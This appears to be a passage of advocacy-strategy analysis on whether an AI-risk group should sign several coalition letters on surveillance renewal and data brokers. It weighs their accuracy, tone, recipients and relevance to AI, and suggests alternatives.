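The June 11 letter would fail. Its request about data brokers fits the mission of a group that worries about concentration of power, but its signers never mention AI, and a 104th name would have added almost nothing. The signers also condemn votes for a "clean" renewal, which is inaccurate because the bill that the 42 Democrats supported contained new approval rules and prison terms for misuse. The coalition may still be right that these changes were inadequate. The convener's campaign against the recipients would be reason enough to refuse to sign.

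The group could reply in two sentences that it supports both reforms but signs only letters addressed to both parties. It could also offer to help with a different letter. ARI's June 18 letter, which made the same two requests to committee leaders of both parties, would be acceptable once its claim about how fast AI works was corrected.

If Americans for Prosperity had invited others to sign the April 10 letter, the decision would have been closer. The letter's recipients and tone would easily be acceptable. But it does not mention AI either, and its proposal to change which companies must assist with surveillance is outside a frontier-risk group's expertise. The claim that "almost all Americans" have had data caught up in the program is also hard for an outsider to check.

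The group could ask for a softer claim and a sentence about AI. If Americans for Prosperity refused, the group could write its own page on what AI can do with purchased data and send it to the same House members. This might take ten hours, about twice as long as signing, but the group would control every word.
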